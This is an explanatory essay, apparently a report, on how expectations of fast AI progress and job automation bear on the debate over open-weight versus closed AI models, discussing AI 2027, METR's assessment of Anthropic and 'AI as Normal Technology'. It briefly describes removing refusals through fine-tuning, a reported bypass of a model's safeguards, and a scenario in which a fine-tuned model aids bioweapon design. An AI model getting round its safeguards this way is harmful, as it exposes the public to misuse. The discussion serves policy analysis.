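# Fast progress toward AGI, the automation of work, and the argument over open AI models

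## What is being argued about

Companies that build large AI models must decide how the public gets to use them. Some publish the finished model as a file that anyone can download, while others keep the file on their own servers and let customers send it requests. This choice has mostly been a matter of business strategy for ordinary software, but it has become a political argument for AI because some forecasters and many developers expect AI systems to match or exceed people at most mental work within a few years and take over much of people's paid work. Some of them conclude from this that powerful models should be open to everyone, and others that the models should stay closed.

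### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all cognitive tasks as well as people, though definitions differ. The most important definition for this argument comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work. Two people who both expect AGI in three years may therefore be predicting different things. Someone using the Charter's definition is predicting machines that can do most jobs, but neither definition implies that employers will give those jobs to machines.

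Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every field. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns a question into an answer. Users of a closed model never get this file and can use the model only through the developer's service. When a tenant types a complaint about a broken boiler into a phone app and gets back a letter to the landlord, the complaint travels to the company's computers. The company can log the text, refuse the request, or replace the model overnight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for governments, lists four closed arrangements: no outside access, an app, an interface through which other programs can send requests (an API), and an interface that also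 lets customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A medical practice can run such a model on its own computer and fine-tune it to write up consultations in the practice's preferred style, without sending patients' notes to another company.

Open-source AI requires more than open weights. Version 1.0 of the definition from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source for software, requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make this possible, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, gives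 an example in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*. Someone who suspects that Reddit posts make a model less safe could remove them from the training data and retrain the model. With only the weights, the user could not do this or even check whether the posts were there. Marcus compares an open-weight release to a cake without the recipe, and names AllenAI's Olmo and Nvidia's Nemotron as models that come with the recipe.

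The security writer Bruce Schneier objects that even the stricter label permits secret training data (Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*). The definition does let a developer withhold the data, but "secret" overstates it, since the developer must still describe all of the data, including where they came from and how it selected them. Most of the models the press calls open source fall well short of either standard. Meta, for instance, released the weights of its Llama models for download, but without the training code and under a restrictive licence.

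The missing data and code matter a great deal for science and trust, but the weights matter most for the argument about power and danger, because anyone who has them can already put the model to new uses. Licence terms do little to prevent this. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to allegations that Llama models had been used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence expressly forbade.

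### What a developer can take back

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete the model, which Bengio and colleagues count as a significant barrier for casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep using it and pass it on. Faults are also harder to fix, because the publisher can only offer a corrected version and hope that people install it, whereas the operator of a closed model can fix a fault for everyone on its own servers.

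The publisher also can't count on the safeguards staying in place. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training on a small number of harmful examples is enough to remove the refusals, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models. Most users couldn't do this themselves, but one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data is more durable, because nobody can reactivate what a model never learned, though a user can still supply the missing information.

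Releasing a model's weights cannot be undone, which is a reason to wait when in doubt. Z.AI waited with its model GLM-5.3. It had vetted security partners test the model first, then broadened access, and released the weights last. But waiting also keeps researchers and small firms from using the weights in the meantime.

Users of a closed model can lose access to it in a single evening. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, so the company switched both models off for all users (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Officials told Anthropic they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the workaround was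 narrow and objected to the recall of a product that it said hundreds of millions of people used. By 1 July it had restored global access to Fable 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would have come too late to affect copies already abroad. Whether that favors closed models depends on one's view of the order. James Landay, a director of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, sees the order as a warning. In the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), he argues that access to closed frontier models could become a bargaining chip in trade disputes, with the people who rely on them caught in the middle.

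### The argument in four steps

People who link fast progress to the release question rarely write the whole argument out. It runs like this:

1. AI will soon match people at most tasks.
2. It will then do most paid work.
3. The income and bargaining power now spread among workers will pass to whoever controls the AI.
4. Therefore the choice between open and closed release matters more than it does for ordinary software.

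Forecasters who accept the first step usually rely on automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering needed to build better ones. If each generation speeds up work on the next, the result could be an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in capability. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI expects AI research by AI to set the pace of progress "within the next few years", though the company sells AI and is hardly a neutral forecaster. Writing in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible that, up to 2030, progress could slow for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. One common measure of the pace is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the hours a skilled person would need.

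A capable model is not enough to automate a job. The spread of a technology into use across firms and households, which economists call diffusion, can lag far behind its invention. Firms have to reorganise, regulators may require a human signature, and customers may prefer a person. OpenAI expects people to keep the job of "deciding what is worth doing", but no one knows how many salaries that would support.

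The third step concerns who gets paid. An employer who needs workers must pay them, and workers who can walk out have some say over their conditions. If software does the job, the money goes to the owners of the scarce resources it needs. This income is rent, meaning income above what is needed to keep a resource in use. The scarce resource might be the model, the chips or the electricity. If five firms offer equally good models, competition pushes the price of using one towards the cost of running it, and the gain passes to customers or to the owners of the chips. "Whoever controls the AI" therefore does not necessarily mean the company that trained it.

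Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describes the stakes in terms similar to those of the third step. He writes in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) that a handful of companies may come to control superintelligence, or people may hold power in a decentralised way, and that he much prefers the latter.

### Two ways to finish it

Suppose all three premises hold. Release then matters a great deal, but nothing so far settles which kind of release is better.

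One argument for open models is that they spread power. If a few firms hold the systems that do most of the work, they decide who gets access, at what price and on what terms. Published weights give other firms, governments and communities something those few cannot withdraw. Tse and colleagues list this diffusion of power among the main benefits of open release. Hardware limits the benefit in practice. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, about a hundred times what a good laptop has, so a household that has the weights may still have to rent a machine to run them. Altman also wants to spread power, but by giving everyone access to AI, which a company can do with closed models. The obvious objection, illustrated by the June order, is that such access lasts only as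 long as the provider and its government allow.

The other possible outcome is that open models spread danger. A model that can replace a biologist or a security engineer can also help someone who wants to make a pathogen or break into a hospital's network, and with open weights the developer can neither see this happening nor stop it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that some models might enable acute misuse if their developers release the weights, while others might concentrate large amounts of power if their developers do not. The same model can pose both risks, because greater capability makes it more useful both to people without capital and to attackers. A forecast of faster progress therefore makes both releasing and withholding the weights look riskier.

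Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and models make possible. If a new open-weight model can explain only what a textbook or last year's model explains, its marginal risk is close to zero, even if the explanation sounds alarming. Anthropic used this reasoning against the June order when it argued that the same bypass would draw out similar capabilities in other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

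Bengio and colleagues point out a weakness in this measure. Each release joins the baseline for the next one, so small increases can compound. To use an invented figure, if every release raised the chance of some attack by 5 percent over the one before, no single release would look serious, but after ten the chance would be 63 percent higher. The open-weight lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it, also matters. Developers can shorten it by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Where the lag is short, keeping a particular model closed only briefly delays the arrival of an open-weight model with the same capability.

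Tse and colleagues add that most evaluations still do not compare a new model systematically with such baselines. They want developers to test the most that a well-resourced attacker could do with the weights after further training, and to use a lower threshold for calling an open model dangerous than for a closed one. They leave out loss of control, the risk of AI systems escaping human direction, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Z.AI has a commercial interest in that conclusion. If the conclusion is right, the case against openness depends mostly on what people would do with the models.

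### If a step fails

If AI does not soon match people at most tasks, the question of whether to release models openly looks much more like the old one about software, and there is time to see harms coming and adapt. The usual reasons for openness remain, such as cheaper research, privacy, and versions for languages that large firms neglect, but so does misuse of existing models.

Suppose instead that AI becomes very capable but people still do most paid work. Workers then keep their bargaining power, and openness is no longer needed to protect it. The argument about misuse remains almost as strong, because it depends only on models being capable, and attackers don't have to wait for employers to adopt them. The argument about workers' income depends on all of the first three steps.

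Machines could also do most of the work while the gains still spread through competition, taxation or broad ownership. Altman suggests that governments may need new economic models for this. Open release could then be one of several ways to share the gains, and perhaps not the best. Finally, someone can accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion by arguing that the owners of chips and power stations have control whether or not the weights are released.

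People who agree about how fast AI will advance can disagree about whether models should be released openly, and vice versa. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects fast change and keeps his company's models closed. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, also expects superintelligence soon and has argued for open models, though Meta has not always released its best ones. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow change and oppose restrictions on open models.

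| | Favours open release | Favours restricted release |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects fast change** | Mark Zuckerberg | Dario Amodei |
| **Expects slow change** | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | |

The position in the empty cell is coherent. Someone who expects decades of gradual change may still want limits on models that produce sexual images of real people, because such images cause harm whether or not AGI is developed.

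Eight cases test the argument. The first two, the scenario *AI 2027* and the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, give rival accounts of the pace of change. The third, the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, deals with what happens to people whose labour nobody needs. The fourth is a pair of economic studies on who gains from open release. The fifth and sixth are OpenAI and Meta, whose practice on openness has shifted over the years. The last two are the release of Kimi K3 and a pair of open letters from July 2026, one of which warned Washington against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models.

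## AI 2027: why some expect superintelligence within a few years

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) makes perhaps the best-known case for expecting AI to overtake people soon. It is a story about an invented American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, when the company's AI becomes superintelligent. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting contest. They and three co-authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

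The idea behind *AI 2027* is much older. I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, and in 1993 Vernor Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would build machines able to improve their own abilities. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* covers this history. *AI 2027* added dates and numbers to the idea so that others could check them.

### From coder to superintelligence

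OpenBrain concentrates on AI that is good at AI research. In March 2027 it has a superhuman coder, which can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. By August it has a superhuman AI researcher, which can also do the other mental work of AI research, such as deciding which experiments to run. A system vastly better than the best human researcher follows in November, and superintelligence in December.

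AI 2027 expresses how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress as a multiplier, which is the speed of progress with AI's help divided by the speed without it. Algorithmic progress means better training methods, which get more capability out of the same computing power.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 assists human researchers | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best research engineers | 3 |
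| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Copies of Agent-3 do most of the research | 10 |
| August 2027 | The company has a superhuman AI researcher | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person | 50 |

At a multiplier of 5, a year's worth of algorithmic progress takes 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4 months. But AI 2027 attributes only about half of AI progress to algorithms. The other half comes from more computing power, which chip factories and power stations still supply at the old pace. Overall progress is therefore (5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 3 times as fast as before, and a year's worth takes four months. At a multiplier of 10, the same calculation gives 5.5, close to AI 2027's figure of about 5.

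The multiplier also measures speed relative to the pace of human researchers. If human researchers would have reached physical limits after another five to ten years of work, a multiplier of 100 would mean reaching the same limits in 18 to 37 days, after which progress would level off.

AI 2027 projects a much smaller speedup in research than the size of its AI workforce might suggest. In the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but algorithmic research goes only four times as fast. A shortage of chips limits experiments. Someone also has to judge which experiments are worth running, a skill researchers call research taste. AI learns it slowly because feedback takes a long time to arrive.

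AI 2027 dates each stage by estimating how long human researchers would need to reach it unaided, then shortening that time according to the multiplier. In an invented example, a step that would take people four years takes about five months at an average multiplier of 10. The timetable holds only if the multiplier rises faster than the remaining problems get harder. If good ideas run out quickly enough, the acceleration fades, however many copies are running.

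### A fast case, and how it has fared

The authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely for superintelligence, was 2027. Their medians, the dates by which they put the chance at one half, were later because AI might still take much longer. Readers often took 2027 for the median. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario in a livelier style, suggested treating it as an "80th percentile fast scenario" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that a vague scenario is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to argue about.

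FutureSearch, which contributed to the forecast behind AI 2027, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters predicted.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that the measurable quantities were advancing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75 percent, and the median prediction gave 84 percent, so the grade depends a good deal on the method. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 percent, using newer data and leaving out some of the older predictions.

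AI 2027 predicted that coding automation would take off in early 2026, and its authors reasonably count that as a success. It also predicted that China's leading developer would be about six months behind, and the measured gap was about seven. But it predicted that the Chinese state would merge its AI companies into one national project by mid-2026, and the AI Futures Project, the authors' organisation, knows of no sign that this has happened. The largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, although the authors now doubt that they chose a good survey to measure it.

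Corrections to the model in 2025 pushed their forecasts later. Then, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is slightly easier than the superhuman coder. A company reaches it when it would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. They assumed in both forecasts that nobody would deliberately slow development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median had been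 about 2030. They said the largest single reason for the change was a report about one company.

### What outsiders can measure

Until that report, forecasters had relied mainly on public tests. The most influential, run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, usually 50 percent. METR determines task length by timing skilled people on the tasks, which mostly involve software. According to the METR figures that *AI 2027* used, the horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, which is about a 3.3-fold increase per year, and every four months after that, which is an eightfold increase. Kokotajlo and his co-authors calculated that if the doubling time kept shrinking, by March 2027 AI could complete software tasks that take a person years, with 80 percent reliability.

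The length of task an AI model can complete depends heavily on the required reliability. METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes for a 50 percent success rate, but at only 27 minutes for 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50 percent figure may be enough for an employer who can check every result, but the 80 percent figure would matter more to one who needs work done correctly without supervision.

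In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Horizons also depend on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, 50 percent horizons will reach years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but 90 percent horizons will be only hours or days. Nobody knows what horizon would let a company do without its engineers, which is partly why the AI Futures Project now gives more weight to other measures.

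The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one score, so it can keep rising after models have mastered any single test. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project took the best score to be 161 and rising by about 15 points a year. A point has no natural meaning, so it is hard to say how a 15-point gain would affect office work. As a rough guide, the project found that the leading AI developer's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, but revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company can spare for customers.

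Most evidence about automated AI research comes from the laboratories themselves. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80 percent of its new code in May 2026. Its programmers still decide what to build and check the results, so the figure doesn't mean they work five times as fast. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February, though its own models did the rating.

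Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI sped up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in about seven months, and Kokotajlo used that trend in his August forecast after discounting it for optimism. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge their own speed. METR's own study of AI-assisted programmers had found gains of only 4 to 20 percent, but METR thought this was an underestimate because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

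### METR's report on Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It had staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to unreleased models' test scores, records of computing power and about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

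The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

Most of this acceleration is invisible to outsiders. TheZvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, in an otherwise unchanged trend. The case for a lasting change depends on models that Anthropic had finished but not released.

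METR's 80 percent estimate also depends on evidence that the public cannot check. Anthropic removed most of what METR considered its most informative evidence, saying it could help other developers go faster. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to verify. METR's independence makes its estimate more credible than a company's own announcement, but the figure is still a judgement that readers must take largely on trust.

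Even a doubling would be a bigger change than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from it to the help that each researcher must be getting. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning goes as follows:

1. Algorithms are only one source of progress. If computing power grows at its old rate, algorithmic progress must be about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
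2. Algorithmic progress in turn needs both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the speed of discovery is proportional to √(labour × compute). With compute unchanged, tripling the speed takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help must keep growing just to hold the new pace. She arrives at roughly tenfold, with wide uncertainty.

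Her result is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff reported for the newest internal model, but those reports came from informal Slack polls, and METR regarded them as very weak evidence. Her figure is also sensitive to the choice of a square root. If labour counted for 70 percent and experiments for 30, tripling the speed would take less than five times the labour.

Lifland and his co-authors inferred from METR's estimates that AI progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which adds roughly 80 percent of the extra 0.9 to the original pace. They calculate that real progress is therefore five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The lead would be smaller under the scenario's own half-and-half rule, by which an overall speed of 1.7 requires a multiplier of 2.4. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 2 to 3 around January 2027, only about two months later.

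### Will the acceleration feed itself?

The November forecasts come from several extrapolations. Lifland and colleagues extended the recent growth in research taste linearly and got a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Extending Anthropic's ratings of how much research it had automated gave late 2027, and extending staff estimates of their productivity gave mid-2028. When Lifland's team kept only the runs of its main model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

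These results support one another less than their number suggests, because several start from Anthropic's own figures or from METR's report on Anthropic. In August, the chance of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 by November was less than 4 percent under the main model, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the fastest of the three. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high. The forecasters mostly blame the model, but they could not settle on what was wrong with it and then used a filtered version of it to forecast 2027.

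METR's estimate could be too high for several reasons. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged both problems. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggested that earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's models, or that the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the first explanation is right, part of the apparent acceleration only corrects for scores that were too low.

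Even if the doubling is real, it need not lead to an explosion. People at Anthropic still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. In August, Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, allowed for steps that must happen one after another, which running more copies of a model cannot shorten. He also thought that unreliable judgement and misaligned behaviour might hold back the automation of coding even as technical skill kept rising.

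Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has put AGI about a decade away. Asked on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025 what the bottlenecks were, he answered, "Actually making it work." His answer predates the models METR examined, so it is not a response to the new data, but a demonstration that succeeds half the time is still far from a dependable product. TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes the new evidence very seriously but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, if no one tries to slow down.

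The evidence suggests that AI is probably speeding up AI research at one leading company, perhaps by a lot, but the scenario's claim that this speed-up will compound is still a forecast. AI research is also unusually well suited to AI tools, because the people who build the tools also use them, work almost entirely on computers and can often test the results automatically. Other firms may adopt the same systems much more slowly.

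### Why OpenBrain keeps its best models

*AI 2027* offers a clear reason to keep powerful models closed, though it was not written to argue about open release. In its scenario, an open-weight model and several rival products catch up with OpenBrain's public model, Agent-0, in early 2026, and the company responds by releasing the better Agent-1. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 internal, citing its dangers but mainly wanting to use it for research. A company in that position gives up a head start with every release, and the head start is worth more the faster AI improves AI.

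In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini to the public in July 2027. It is a cheaper, weaker version of a model the company has had since March. A week before the release, OpenBrain gives Agent-3-mini to outside testers, one of whom fine-tunes it on published data about biological weapons and finds that it could help amateurs design such a weapon. The safeguards hold while the model runs on OpenBrain's servers, but the American government fears that terrorists with the weights could destroy civilisation. The danger in the scenario therefore comes from access to the weights, which an open release would provide.

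But closed weights can still be stolen. In the scenario, Chinese operatives copy Agent-2 in February 2027, taking it in fragments from about 25 servers in under two hours with an insider's help. The theft gives the second-strongest competitor a model that the public still doesn't have. The authors' later grading suggests that theft remains a concern. In August 2026 they judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was yet secure against current AI agents, and in November they added that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman researcher, and perhaps the weights too.

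The scenario can also support an argument for open models. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that even if OpenBrain's AI is obedient, power by default ends up with a few dozen technology executives and members of the US executive branch, which he calls "technofeudalism". Someone who fears that outcome more than bioweapons could see the scenario as a reason to publish the weights early. Alexander and his co-authors instead want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

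### The open models left out

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, conceded that open models were "pretty good" but predicted that they would fall further behind within a couple of years. Aschenbrenner argued that the leading laboratories were making nearly all the important algorithmic advances and had stopped publishing them.

*It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...* quotes Aschenbrenner's prediction and replies that the gap seemed to be closing, citing an Epoch estimate of about one year. His forecast has not done well on later public measurements either, but those compare only released models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR learned of three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October 2026 but not yet released.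 If laboratories hold back more of their best work, the gap could widen without showing up in public tests.

The critic's main complaint was that scenario writers give open models too little attention. The essay slightly overstates this by saying that *AI 2027* never mentions them. An open-weight model does catch up with Agent-0, but open models play no part after that. The critic argues that this leaves out the risks that are hardest to contain. If open models trail by a year, any capability that frightens OpenBrain's own safety staff in 2027 will be available on anyone's computer in 2028. North Korea or a terrorist group could then download a year-old frontier-level model instead of training its own.

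Kokotajlo replied in the comments that he expected open-weight models to be too weak before 2028 to make a pandemic virus on their own, and that he thought few groups wanted one. He said a minor laboratory might later release the equivalent of the February 2027 model, but by then the government and leading companies would have an "army of superintelligences" to find the terrorists or contain the damage. He wrote that a year's lag during an intelligence explosion "is so long that it means irrelevance". He also said that he was not confident and that the authors had been short of space.

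His reply makes sense if progress is as fast as in the story. In July 2027, the story's trailing companies release something close to what OpenBrain had in January. At the old pace, a six-month lag means being six months of progress behind, but when overall progress is five times as fast, the same lag means being two and a half years' worth behind.

A better model does not by itself make an older one less dangerous. A pathogen design that worked in 2027 still works in 2028 unless someone has built defences against it. The defence Kokotajlo proposes requires superintelligent systems that are obedient and free to watch everyone. That assumes a lot, and it would give the owners of those systems the power that worries people who favour open release.

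The reply is weakest in the future that the authors now recommend, in which leading companies pause. The frontier would stop moving, giving developers of open models time to catch up. With a lag of seven months, a one-year pause would be long enough for them to match the paused systems, unless it also bound them. The critic had raised a version of this point about the scenario's gentler ending, in which the leading company slows down. In that ending, the superintelligent defenders arrive later, so dangers that require only last year's model have longer to spread.

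## AI as Normal Technology: the case for slow change and the record on jobs so far

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that AI will change the economy over decades, however fast the models improve. They focus on what happens after a model is released, whereas *AI 2027* follows a model's progress inside the company that builds it. The technologies they call "normal" include electricity and the internet, and they allow that machines may one day do every task people do now. If they are right about the pace, people could still do most paid work for a long time after AI can match them at most tasks.

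### From a new model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide what people usually lump together as AI progress into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, which move at different speeds. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread that follows. For example, a laboratory can double a model's test score in a year without shortening the time a hospital needs to approve a new tool.

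Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners first swapped the steam engine for electric power and left the rest of the factory alone, which gained them little. The large gains came when they rebuilt the factory around the production line, since electricity could deliver power wherever a machine needed it. Owners also had to change how they hired, trained and supervised workers. All this took about 40 years. Narayanan (2026) returned to the example in a July conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* He argued that the hope that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for workers repeats the factory owners' mistake. He expects the reorganisation of work to take decades, and thinks it has hardly begun even among programmers, who took up AI early.

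Where mistakes can cause serious harm, safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could rely on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Such errors are hard to spot in a complex model. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still used simple, decades-old statistical methods.

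AI also learns more slowly where it can't practise freely. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved with practice too, as better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. But this took over two decades, because crashes during practice can kill people. Much of what office workers know is even harder for AI to learn through practice, because nobody has written it down.

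For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor distrust forecasts that rest on test scores. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 percent of people taking the American bar exam, but the exam rewards remembering the law, which language models do well. A lawyer preparing a filing has to choose a strategy, and reasonable lawyers disagree about which is best. The tasks whose automation would change the profession most are therefore the hardest to test.

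Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that when machines take over a task, its price tends to fall and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do. Because the list of economically valuable tasks keeps changing, an AI system that could do everything on today's list might not be able to do everything on the list ten years from now. They expect many of the new jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it has done it. This argument holds only while people remain better or cheaper at the new tasks. A system that learned new tasks as quickly as people do would take over those as well.

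### How fast is AI spreading?

In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, according to a survey cited in "AI as Normal Technology." But most used it only occasionally, and it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. The survey report compares this with personal computers, which 20 percent of adults had adopted within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer cost a lot of money and a chatbot costs nothing to try, so counting users may overstate how fast AI is being adopted.

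*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that a company can deploy a new capability to hundreds of millions of people in a day without those people using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. Surveys showing that most doctors use AI can also mislead, because many of those doctors use it to transcribe notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

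The thinking models are weaker evidence for slow change than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it had the software choose the right kind of model automatically, and use of thinking models rose sharply, though few people had learned a new habit or reorganised anything. The main obstacle had been a menu, which OpenAI removed. Some obstacles to diffusion are that easy to remove, while others, like the layout of a factory, are much harder to change, and nobody knows the proportions in advance.

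The electricity comparison has another weakness. Factories had to adapt to electric motors because the motors couldn't adapt to them, but an AI agent might learn to use the software, forms and meetings an office already has, as a new employee does. New firms can also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older ones. Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer, which is that regulators, courts and customers delay new firms too. They mention air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious. But a tax adviser or an advertising agency faces far smaller obstacles than air traffic control does.

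### Where the two camps agree

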